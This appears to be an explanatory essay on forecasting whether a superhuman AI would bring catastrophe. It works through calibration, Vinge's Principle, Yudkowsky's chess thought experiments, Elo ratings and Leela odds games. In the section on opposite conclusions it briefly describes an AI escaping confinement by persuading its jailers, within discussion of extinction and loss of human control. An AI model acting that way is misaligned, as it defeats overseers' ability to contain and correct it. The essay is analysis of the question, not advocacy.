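# Can catastrophe be given a confident probability when a superior agent's actions cannot be predicted?

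## What is being asked, and why does unpredictability seem to point both ways?

A chess player who meets a far stronger opponent cannot predict the opponent's next move, but can predict the winner before the game starts with little risk of error.

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that nobody can predict what a machine far more capable than people would do, but that one can predict where its actions would lead. They expect the result to be catastrophe. Other writers agree that the machine's actions can't be predicted, and conclude from this that nobody can justify a confident probability of catastrophe, high or low. The question is how confident a probability anyone can justify without being able to predict the actions that would cause the catastrophe.

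Catastrophe here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A superior agent is one that, in a given domain, chooses actions better suited to its goals than we could choose. A chess program on a phone, for example, is a superior agent only in chess.

### Actions, outcomes and calibration

An action is a single move by the agent, such as putting a bishop on a certain square. An outcome is a broad class of end states. "Black wins" is an outcome because a huge number of different final positions count as a win for Black. "Humanity loses control for good" is another, and it covers histories that have almost nothing else in common. Such classes are vague, but a prediction about them still has content. Yudkowsky (2008) notes in *Belief in Intelligence* that predicting a win for Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, doesn't specify the final position,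 but a vast set of possible positions would prove the prediction false.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Having a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow roughly means being willing to pay up to 70 pence for a ticket that pays one pound if it rains.

The usual test of someone's credences is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the things she gives a probability of 10% happen, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Good calibration can take very little knowledge. Suppose a forecaster looks at a thousand chess positions, each with 37 legal moves, and gives every move a probability of 1/37, or about 2.7%. Exactly 1,000 of her 37,000 predictions come true, which is 1/37 of them, so she is perfectly calibrated. She needs to know only the rules of chess, and her calibration would be the same whether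 the player was a beginner or a champion.

A heavily biased coin shows the same thing. Suppose it lands heads 99 times in 100, and a forecaster who has never studied it gives heads and tails 0.5 each before every toss. One of her two predictions comes true each time, so half of everything she called 50% likely happens, and she is calibrated. A forecaster who has studied the coin gives 0.99 to heads and 0.01 to tails. She is also calibrated, but only her probabilities are useful to a gambler. Statisticians call the quality she adds sharpness, meaning that her probabilities are far from even while still being calibrated. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 merely because it will either happen or not is like the first forecaster.

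### Two meanings of "confident"

People call a probability confident in two senses, and much of the dispute about AI depends on which one they mean. They may mean that the credence is extreme (close to 0 or 1), or that it is resilient, so new evidence or argument would be unlikely to change it much. A resilient credence need not be extreme.

A credence can be hard to shift without being extreme. If you have watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred thousand tosses, your credence in heads on the next toss is 0.5, which is as far from extreme as a credence can be, and ten heads in a row would barely change it.

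Now suppose the coin is bent, and you have no idea which way or by how much. Your credence in heads on the first toss is again 0.5, but it rests on much less knowledge of the coin, so ten heads in a row ought to raise it a great deal. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every degree of bias as equally likely at the outset, gives a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.92, that the next toss is heads.

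Extreme probabilities can also be fragile. A traveller may be 95% sure that the last train leaves at ten past eleven because it did last year, but checking the new timetable could bring that probability close to zero.

So when somebody puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.95, the complaint "you cannot be that confident" can mean two things. The critic may think the number should be closer to 0.5, or may accept 0.95 as a fair reading of today's arguments but doubt that it would survive next year's. Moving to 0.5 answers only the first objection. Someone who insists on 0.5 and lets no argument change it is claiming to know a lot, much as the owner of the well-tested coin does, and needs grounds for that claim.

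An argument may also be bounded, meaning that it supports only a floor, a ceiling or a range rather than a single number. Suppose, using invented figures, that catastrophe by one particular route requires somebody to build a superior agent and that agent to escape human control. If the chance that anyone builds it is 0.6, then 0.6 is a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe by this route, however likely escape is. If the route has a probability of at least 0.2, then 0.2 is also a floor on the probability of catastrophe from all causes together. A person could accept both figures and have no settled view about where the route's probability lies between them, or even about whether other causes push the total above 0.6.

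Insurers routinely work with ranges. *Data Science Lessons From a Predictive Chess Model*, a set of slides on forecasting, gives the example of a company that puts a house's chance of flood damage over five years at 10%, with 95% confidence that the figure lies between 5% and 15%. If the insured houses stand close together, the company's best estimate should still be ten floods per hundred houses, but the interval is wider because a single flood would reach many of them at once.

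### Where the problem came from

The difficulty of foreseeing a superior agent's actions first became famous as a problem for novelists. Vernor Vinge was a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In 1962, in his last year at school, he set out to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his younger sister found the plot dull except for the part about an experimental chimpanzee. He wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought it. Vinge planned to write the important story, with a human hero, after "Bookworm, Run!" had made him famous.

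Vinge never wrote that story. Campbell rejected a similar attempt in a letter that began by telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge could write about the chimpanzee because its enhancement only raised it to roughly human intelligence, which a human author can imagine. He could not show the thoughts of a mind well above his own without first thinking them himself.

Vinge drew a broader conclusion from this failure. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI, reprints a passage from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* in its article *Vinge's Law*. In that passage, he described the creation of greater intelligences as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. Yudkowsky reworded Vinge's point as the law in the article's title, that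 characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

The law restricts less than it may seem to. A writer of ordinary ability can say that a brilliant detective names the murderer, or that a chess prodigy beats the champion, but cannot invent reasoning or moves of that quality. Vinge had trouble depicting how a superior mind thinks, and it takes a further argument to show that we are equally unable to predict its effects on the world.

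### Vinge's Principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same thought outside fiction, as a claim about prediction. It says that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997.

1. Suppose that in any chess position you could name the exact move that Deep Blue would make.
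2. You could then sit down at a board and make that move yourself, every time.
3. You would therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays much better than you do.
5. So you cannot name its exact move in every position.

To build a program that played chess better than they did, Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up knowing its moves in advance.

The argument rules out only the ability to predict every action exactly. A novice can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and can always spread probabilities over the legal moves, as in the case of the 37. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have formally proved a similar result, that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans (Yampolskiy 2019). That would still allow occasional correct predictions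 and rough forecasts.

One reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to find its exact move. This is true, but it does not refute the argument, because that person would also be playing at Deep Blue's strength, though too slowly for any chess clock. The objection does show that an agent is superior only within given limits of time and tools, and the article restricts its claim about superhuman chess to prediction without a machine's help.

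The principle has an exception. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) lasts nine moves at most, and many children learn to play it without ever losing. Against someone who knows the game, even the most powerful computer can only draw. The argument fails here at its fourth step, because no agent can play better than a person who already plays perfectly. The exception applies to domains that are both very simple and closed, so that nothing outside the known rules can affect the outcome.

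Writers in this field call a domain rich if it is too complicated for perfect play. Chess is rich even though all its rules are known. Most of what matters outside games is richer still, because people do not know all the rules. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* counts human psychology among the rich domains, and gives the example of a person from the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. That person would not have thought of the design, and might not even recognise it as a way to cool a room. If our position is similar, a superior agent's actions would be harder to predict in the world at large than in chess.

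### Two opposite conclusions

Vinge's Principle is about actions. People have drawn two incompatible conclusions from it about outcomes:

- Since nobody can predict what a superior agent will do, nobody can say anything about how things will turn out.
- Since a superior agent will find its way to its goal by moves that we cannot foresee, the outcome is nearly settled, as it is for the weaker player at chess.

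Vinge came first, and he leaned towards making no prediction. In Lightspeed magazine's *Interview: Vernor Vinge*, he recalls using the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982, where he remarked that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He added in the interview that one could explain the present to Mark Twain in a day or two, but never to a goldfish. According to his own bibliography, his first printed piece on the subject appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described the "opaque wall across the future" that he and his fellow writers had come to feel.

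In the same essay, Vinge nevertheless named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result. He also argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would sooner or later talk them into opening the door. He predicted that outcome even though he could not have said what the prisoner would tell them.

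The strict version of his view is called the event horizon thesis, after the boundary of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. In *Event Horizon Thesis*, a 2012 entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, steven0461 states it as the claim that the results will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of earlier technologies were not. The entry's supporting argument is about what a superintelligence would *do*, and closely resembles the one about Deep Blue. Getting from unpredictable actions to unpredictable results takes an extra step. The whole disagreement depends on that step, and people still take it. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, holds that nobody can foresee futures of this kind.

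Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the opposite conclusion. In an essay for its blog, Yudkowsky (2007) separated Vinge's "event horizon" from two other ideas also called "singularity", and observed that the strong versions of the three tend to contradict one another. For example, anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong form of the event horizon. In October 2008 he published the essays that later writers have relied on, including *Belief in Intelligence* and, on 24 October, *Expected Creative Surprises*, which introduced the example with 37 moves. In them he argued that one can know the consequence of a chess master's moves without knowing the moves.

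Around 2015, the Arbital articles gave the ideas their present names, Vinge's Principle and Vingean uncertainty. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of an agent's actions, but more sure of their outcome, as the agent becomes more capable.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement includes *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which uses Stockfish 17, a current chess program, in place of Deep Blue. According to the supplement, the smarter AIs are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they will do and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". In chess, that destination is known before the game begins.

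## How can an outcome be predicted when the moves cannot?

A weak player can be sure that Stockfish will win without being able to name its next move, even though the result of a chess game follows entirely from the moves. In the same 2008 essay that introduced the 37 legal moves, Yudkowsky showed that a person's beliefs about the moves need not settle what they believe about the result. He imagined two opponents whose moves he would forecast in exactly the same way, but whose games against him he would expect to end differently.

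### An opponent made of guesses

The thought experiment has five steps.

1. Somebody shows Yudkowsky, who by his own account played about two games of chess a year, a position and asks what Kasparov would play. He gives every legal move a probability.
2. He does the same for any other position that could arise. Suppose that his probabilities are well calibrated, though far from sharp.
3. A computer now plays chess by drawing its moves at random with those probabilities. If he gave a knight move 12%, the computer plays it 12% of the time.
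4. Yudkowsky plays one game against the computer and one against Kasparov. In any given position, he makes the same forecast of the next move for both opponents.
5. He expects to beat the computer easily and to lose to Kasparov.

The computer plays worse than Yudkowsky, because he always plays the best move he can see, and the computer plays that move only as often as he expects Kasparov to. The computer also makes blunders that he thinks Kasparov would hardly ever make. Each is unlikely, but most positions have many possible blunders. If a position has twenty terrible moves and he gives each a 0.2% chance, the computer plays one of them 4% of the time. At that rate, it has about an 80% chance of playing at least one terrible move in a 40-turn game.

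If Yudkowsky's probabilities are calibrated, Kasparov also makes a move that looks terrible to Yudkowsky on about 4% of his turns. But he does so when the move is better than it looks, for example when he gives up his queen to win by force a few moves later. The computer gives up its queen just as often, but usually gains nothing by doing so.

*Belief in Intelligence* gives a version with two human players, in which Kasparov faces "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't good enough to compete for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he predicts either player's move by looking for the best one he can find. He still thinks Kasparov is more likely to win than Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of the result.

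### Why equal forecasts give unequal results

Kasparov's choice depends on how strong each move is, which Yudkowsky doesn't know. The computer's choice depends only on the probabilities Yudkowsky assigned to Kasparov's moves and a random number generator. He may think both opponents are equally likely to put the bishop on a certain square, but he gets evidence that the move is good only if Kasparov makes it. The two opponents have the same distribution over moves, but different joint distributions over moves and their values.

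This explanation leaves a puzzle about chess, because chess hides nothing. Yudkowsky knows the rules and sees the whole board, and the value of every move follows from the two. Imagine an observer who is logically omniscient, meaning that she knows everything that follows from what she knows, and suppose that she somehow held Yudkowsky's forecasts for both opponents. She could work out the probability of any complete game by multiplication:

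P(whole game) = P(first move) × P(second move, given the first) × P(third move, given the first two) × …

Her own replies would enter the product in the same way against either opponent, so every complete game would have the same probability against Kasparov as against the computer. Her total probability of losing would then also be the same, and it would be inconsistent for her to expect to beat one opponent and lose to the other.

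Yudkowsky can expect Kasparov to win without predicting his moves because he doesn't calculate the outcome by multiplying move probabilities. With only ten plausible moves a turn, 40 turns allow 10^40 sequences, too many for anyone to go through. He can assign probabilities to the next move in a given position, but his belief about who will win comes separately, from what he knows about Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, which retells the story with Deep Blue and a randomised "RandomBlue", says that our beliefs about the consequences of the agent's actions are not fully contained in our probabilities for those actions.

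An omniscient observer would see at once which moves were best and expect Kasparov to play good ones, so her forecasts for the two opponents, unlike Yudkowsky's, would differ from the first move. The essay *vingean agency* notes that looking at an agent from a logically omniscient perspective removes this kind of agency. The discussion there compares the mistake to trying to understand entropy without any notion of uncertainty. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the stronger player as someone who knows more truths than we do about the vast space of possible games, an idea that Yudkowsky and Soares were surprised not to find as standard in computer science.

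Arbital claims that the difference between the two opponents is possible only because the observer lacks logical omniscience, which is true for chess but not in general. *Belief in Intelligence* also describes a visitor to a strange city whose friend is driving him to the airport. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from another part of the city. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

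If the driver instead chose left, right or straight on at random, with the probabilities the visitor assigns to each turn, the visitor's forecast for each junction would be the same, but he would almost certainly miss his plane. Even a perfect reasoner could be in the visitor's position, because reasoning alone can't reveal the layout of the streets. The friend has an advantage over the visitor because she has seen the streets, whereas Kasparov has an advantage because he has worked out more of what the rules of chess imply. A superior agent in the wider world could have both advantages.

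### A model with ten moves

A small model, invented here for illustration, shows how much an advantage of this kind can matter. On each turn, a player chooses one of ten moves. Each move has a value, a number measuring how much it helps the player win. The observer knows nothing that distinguishes the moves, so she treats each value as an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

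One player picks one of ten moves at random, and another sees the values of all ten and picks the highest. The observer has to give each move a 10% chance whichever player is choosing, because nothing she knows favours one move over another. But the random player's moves have an average value of 0, while the highest of ten such draws averages about 1.54.

Few agents are perfect, so suppose the players have only estimates of the values and choose the move with the highest estimate. Let r be the correlation between their estimates and the true values, where 0 means the estimates are worthless and 1 means they are perfect. The average value of the chosen move is r × 1.54. The observer still gives each move a 10% chance of being chosen.

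Suppose a game lasts 40 turns and the player wins if the values add up to more than 10. The random player's total averages 0, with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. A total of 10 is about 1.6 standard deviations above that average, so the random player wins about 6% of the time. A player with r = 0.1 averages a total of 6.2, with nearly the same spread, and wins about 27% of the time.

| Correlation r | Observer's probability for each move | Average total after 40 turns | Chance that the total exceeds 10 |
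|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 10% | 0 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 6.2 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 12.3 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 18.5 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 30.8 | over 99.9% |
| 1 (perfect) | 10% | 61.6 | practically 100% |

The result is easier to predict than any single turn because the advantage grows faster than the variation due to luck. The average total grows in proportion to the number of turns, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. On a single turn, the player with r = 0.5 has about a 71% chance of getting more than 0.25, a fortieth of the required total, and the random player has a 40% chance. Over 40 turns, the first player's chance of exceeding the required total is over 99.9%, and the random player's is 6%.

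The observer needs to know r to use the table. If she thinks r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, she should give the player about a 64% chance of winning. Watching which squares the pieces go to won't help her unless she can judge the moves. She also needs to know the player's goal, because a player with r = 0.5 who was trying to lose would end with an average total of about −31.

In the model, the opponent never replies, whereas a real one would try to block the best moves. The values of the moves simply add up, whereas in chess one blunder can undo 39 good moves. The target of 10 is also arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to it. With a target of 40, the player with r = 0.5 would win only about 6% of the time. So the model shows that someone can be confident of the outcome with no idea what the moves will be, but it gives no reason to be that confident about any particular contest.

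### Does a surprising move make defeat more certain?

Yudkowsky argued that when the randomised computer plays a move he considered very unlikely, it has probably blundered, but when a stronger player does so, that player has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed. He concluded that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose.

In the ten-move model, suppose nine moves look ordinary, as before, and the tenth looks bad, with an average value of −2 and the same spread. A perfect chooser plays the bad-looking move only about once in 900 turns. When that happens, the observer should raise her estimate of the move's value from −2 to about +1. If the chooser had played an ordinary-looking move instead, the observer would have put its value at about 1.5. The surprising move therefore leaves her slightly less worried than an ordinary one would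 have.

A bad-looking move can be the best available because it is much better than it looked or because the other nine are unusually poor. Very large deviations are so rare under a normal distribution that both usually contribute. When the perfect chooser plays the bad-looking move, the best of the other nine averages only about 0.7, compared with the usual 1.5. In chess, the surprising move may be the least bad way out of an awkward position.

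Arbital makes the same inference more carefully. If Deep Blue plays move *z* instead of move *x*, it must have rated *z* above *x* and every other move. The article allows that *x* may have been worth less than we thought, but argues that an unlikely move can beat all the others only if its value is unexpectedly high compared with our own estimate. This holds in the model, where the estimate rises by three points. The article also says that the rest of the game will go worse for us than we expected, but this doesn't follow in the model. The surprising move is better than we thought any particular move was, since those averaged 0, but worse than the 1.5 we expected the opponent to find. Our forecast of the game already assumed that the opponent would find a good move.

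Yudkowsky's claim can still be true if values have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under the normal distribution. Suppose a queen sacrifice is worth −5 in 99 cases out of 100 and +5 in the other. A perfect chooser will play it only when it is worth +5, so the move is very bad news for the other side. Real queen sacrifices may well be like this, since most lose quickly and a few win outright.

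A surprise can be evidence that the opponent is stronger than we had thought, which would also make the claim true, but it can just as well be evidence that he is weaker. Say the observer is 99% sure that her opponent is a perfect chooser and thinks there is a 1% chance that he picks among the ten moves at random. A random player makes the bad-looking move one time in ten, and a perfect chooser makes it about one time in 900. After seeing it, she should be only about 53% sure that he is perfect. For the move to worry rather than encourage her, she must already be very sure of his skill, as Yudkowsky was of Kasparov's. With an agent that has no track record, an odd move may be a mistake.

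Yudkowsky and Soares make the point more cautiously in *If Anyone Builds It*. They write that a surprising move from a smarter player implies a fact about chess that we didn't know, and that this fact affects what result we expect, though they don't say in which direction.

### How unpredictable are the moves in practice?

The ten-move model exaggerates our ignorance by assuming that the observer knows nothing about the moves. Real moves are often easy to guess. In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* (2012), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, recalls a cheating scandal at the 2006 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik had matched a chess program's choice on 29 of the last 32 moves of one game. Regan found that 21 of those moves were forced and five were ties between several good options, so only six gave any information about whether Kramnik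 was following the program.

Regan went on to build a statistical model that gives every legal move a probability. Its inputs are the player's rating, which is a number for playing strength, and the value that a chess program gives to each move. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) explains the calculation. Let δ be how much worse a move is than the program's first choice, scaled down when one side is already well ahead. Then

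z = (δ / s)^c and p = p₁^exp(z),

where p is the probability of the move and p₁ that of the program's first choice, which is set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter s measures how well the player notices small differences in value (a lower s is better), and c how reliably the player avoids large mistakes (a higher c is better). Regan fits both to thousands of moves by players of about the same rating.

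In one example position, White can recapture a pawn in three ways. For strong amateurs, rated about 2050, the model gives a 58% probability to recapturing with a pawn, 14% with the knight and 10% with the bishop. In 155 database games with this position, White recaptured with the pawn 151 times, with the knight four times and never with the bishop. The model's probability for the pawn recapture was too low, probably because many players know the position from opening books.

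The same post gives figures for 26,450 positions from games between players of that strength. The players made the program's first choice of move about 47% of the time and its second choice about 18% of the time, so anyone with a chess program could have guessed nearly half of their moves. This is compatible with Vinge's Principle, which rules out only predicting every move of a stronger player. It also suggests that a stronger player may win through a few moves and otherwise play mostly what the loser would have played.

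However, Regan makes these forecasts using programs that play chess better than the people he is forecasting. Nobody has a program that could rank a superhuman AI's options in the world at large, so his success with human players gives little reason to expect similar success in forecasting such an AI.

Checking a player's moves against a stronger judge is also a better way to update on the player's skill than counting surprises. Regan examined 71 moves from four games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, after an accomplice had confessed to cheating in those games. The model predicted that someone with the player's rating would agree with a strong program on 60.1% of the moves, give or take 10.7 points, but the player agreed on 71.8%. The quality of those moves corresponded to a rating of 3240, compared with 2547 in the player's other five games at the event.

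A later version of the model had good overall figures that hid bad individual forecasts. It closely matched the frequencies of many kinds of move, but gave almost no chance to a rook move that 94 of 911 players had chosen in one well-known position. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* compares this to timing a race with a box of broken watches, each stuck at a different time. Even though none of the watches timed a runner, the overall results look right if the stuck times happen to have the same spread as the runners' real times.

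### Steering and averaging

Yudkowsky called the drive to the airport scientifically remarkable. People usually predict an outcome by working forward from the present, and when there is a shortcut, it usually predicts the intermediate steps too. For example, if a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and the same rule gives its state at every minute in between. The visitor can use what he knows about his friend to predict where the car will end up, but nothing about its route.

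Richard Kennaway replied, in a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, that this is not strange, because it is true of every control system. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. We can know the result without knowing the actions, he argued, because the system adjusts its actions to produce that result. An outsider can detect a control system by noticing that the result stays the same while the actions vary.

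Kennaway is right that predicting an outcome in this way does not require a superior agent. But the thermostat's actions are hard to predict only because we don't know the weather. Anyone with a thermometer and the settings could say when it will switch on, whereas Kasparov's moves stay unpredictable even when we can see the whole board. The thermostat also shows that knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict the outcome. If someone leaves the windows open in a hard frost, a small heater will run all night and the room will still be cold.

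In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to describe three ways to predict a system. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature to trace the effects of its physical state. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed and work out what its program will do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals and ask which action would be most rational given them. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict in the first two ways. He wrote that an opponent could refuse to take the intentional stance toward such a computer, but would then have to accept losing to it.

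Dennett was writing about predicting moves, which he admitted is very precarious. Such predictions can fail because the predictor has misjudged the computer's goals or information, or because he "simply" isn't as good as the computer at finding the best move. The second problem, which is Vinge's, affects only predictions of moves. A player who cannot find the best move can still reason that the computer's goal is to win, that it has the information it needs, and that it is good at using it. The visitor needed to know much the same three things about his friend.

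The intentional stance has limits. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which turns the idea into mathematics, finds that one can always treat an unbounded reasoner as updating its beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule, but not always a bounded one. Even if treating a system as an agent with a certain goal has worked so far, that success doesn't explain why it works. Without an explanation, we have less reason to trust the method in circumstances unlike those we have observed.

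Other outcomes are predictable even though nothing is aiming at them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their argument with a lottery ticket and an ice cube. Your ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but the ice will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares call such predictions "easy calls" and predictions like the path of a molecule "hard calls".

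One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* thought that predicting a Kasparov win at chess was no more impressive than predicting that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom. We can't calculate how the ball will bounce, but we know where it will finish, and we don't credit gravity with intelligence. Another reader answered that if we knew the probabilities for every bounce, we could prove from them alone that the ball reaches the bottom. To predict that Kasparov will win, we need to know not only the probabilities for the moves but also that he is trying to win.

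We can use Yudkowsky's randomised opponent to tell the two kinds of prediction apart, by replacing each step with a random draw from the observer's own probabilities and checking whether the outcome changes. The pinball still reaches the hole and the ice still melts, because nearly all the possible paths lead to those outcomes. We can call this prediction by averaging. Kasparov's win and the arrival at the airport no longer happen, because they depended on somebody choosing steps that led to them. We can call this prediction by steering.

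The two kinds also respond differently to obstacles. A pinball comes to rest somewhere else if its hole is blocked, but a driver whose road is closed takes another road to the airport. She may even drive away from the airport for a while to reach the motorway. A third reader remarked that water, by contrast, does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

The lottery is a special case because the person who buys a ticket has the goal of winning. She may think hard about her numbers, but her choice has no correlation with the draw. In a lottery with six numbers out of 59, her chance of the jackpot is about 1 in 45 million however clever she is. She is like the player with r = 0 in the ten-move model, and we can predict her failure by counting the possible draws.

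In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a largely favourable review of the book, Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the kind of certainty that natural laws have. The objection is fair. We are sure the ice cube will melt because the arrangements of molecules in which it melts vastly outnumber the others, whoever drops it into the glass. Chess has no such imbalance, since two players moving at random would win about equally often. Anyone who predicts a win for the stronger player is relying on that player's goal and on the difference in skill, and can be no surer of the result than of those.

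## When is the stronger player's win close to certain?

A chess player's rating goes up after good results and down after bad ones. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, a formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo gives

expected score of the stronger player = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Two players with equal ratings each expect half a point per game. The stronger player expects 0.76 points with a rating gap of 200, 0.91 with a gap of 400 and 0.99 with a gap of 800. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

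An expected score isn't the probability of a win, because it also counts draws. The Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess’s rating stalemate* (2026) reports that over 70% of games between elite grandmasters end in draws, and that most rating systems treat a draw as half a win and half a loss without estimating how likely it is. With an expected score of 0.99, the stronger player could lose at most 1% of games, or draw at most 2%.

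The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* compares the best chess computer with the best human. It gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 and the human record as 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen. The gap of 818 points implies that Carlsen would score slightly less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish. The essay's guess is that this would come from two draws.

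That calculation treats ratings from two different scales as if they were on one. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing engines, and people by playing people. The choice of opponents makes a large difference even when they are all human. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), a report from the project behind another top engine, rates one of its programs from a single set of games against people. The program's rating is 2582 on the blitz (fast chess) scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, 2860 on the website Lichess's scale, and 3036 on Chess.com's. If the true gap between Stockfish and Carlsen were 500 points, Stockfish's expected score would be 0.95 instead of 0.99.

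Within one pool, the formula deserves trust because organisers can check it against a huge number of games, all played under fixed rules and with the same starting pieces for both players. Nobody has such a record for contests between people and machines over control of the world, so it matters how well the forecast holds up when the rules can change or the sides start unequal.

### Starting without a piece

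In an odds game, the stronger player starts with a piece missing. Leela's developers have trained versions of their chess engine for these games. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers, and anyone can play them through Lichess. Kaufman and the Leela project reported the results below. Both have an interest in impressive scores, but the games are public.

In March 2024, the first version gave the grandmaster David Navara an extra knight and lost clearly. By December, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), a version with a network specialised for odds play could beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. Liang won none of the ten games where each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move, but he didn't lose any of the other four.

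Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, then played eight games at knight odds with an hour on his clock and won the match by a point. Kaufman (2025) also reports, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, drew one and lost eight of nine fast games that week. Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, lost both his matches, though he did a little better than Caruana at knight odds (Kaufman, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, 2025) and better still with an extra rook (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025).

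The table also includes a match from Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and two sets of rook-odds games from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela's missing piece | Human side | Human's time | Human wins | Draws | Leela wins | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
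| Knight | Navara (March 2024, older version) | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 6 | 2 | 2 | 70% |
| Knight | Caruana | 3 min + 2 s | 0 | 1 | 8 | 6% |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 1 | 2 | 13 | 12.5% |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s | 2 | 2 | 14 | 17% |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 2 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 2 | 5 | 7 | 32% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9 | 11 | 39 | 25% |
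| Rook | Club players to international masters, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 5 | 8 | 18 | 29% |
| Queen | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess for one-minute games | 1 min | 58 | 50 | 338 | 19% |

Superior skill can evidently make up for a lot of missing material. The results also support the extreme forecast for ordinary games, and this doesn't require comparing rating pools. If Nakamura loses 13 of 16 games with an extra knight, he would be unlikely to do better without it.

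At these handicaps, though, a confident forecast must account for the time limit. Kaufman counted no losses for Leela in nearly 1,000 one-minute games at knight odds, and two losses in nearly 1,500 blitz games. A thousand games without a loss would justify putting the chance of losing the next one below about 0.3%, if the next opponent resembles the earlier ones. But Benjamin, rated about 300 points below Caruana, had an hour to think and won two of eight games.

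*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, a post from the project, explains that extra time helps the side that is ahead in material much more than it helps the stronger player. The side ahead already has a winning position and needs time mainly to avoid mistakes. So anyone strong enough to win the slow games has some time limit at which the match would be even. Kaufman guessed that for Nakamura at knight odds, this limit would be ten minutes plus five seconds a move.

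The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at rook odds, changing from blitz to slow chess lowers the machine's rating by about 600 points. By Elo's formula, a player with a 600-point advantage would be expected to score 97%. In slow chess, the project estimates that a human would break even at a rating of about 2400 with an extra rook, or 2600 with an extra knight. With equal pieces, a player rated 2600 would expect about one point in 560 games against an engine rated 3700. The comparison is rough, since Leela moves in a second or two in the odds games, but it gives an idea of how much an extra knight and a slow clock help the human.

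Some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A player with only a king can never give checkmate, so even the best possible engine could not win from that position.

### Weaknesses that the record does not show

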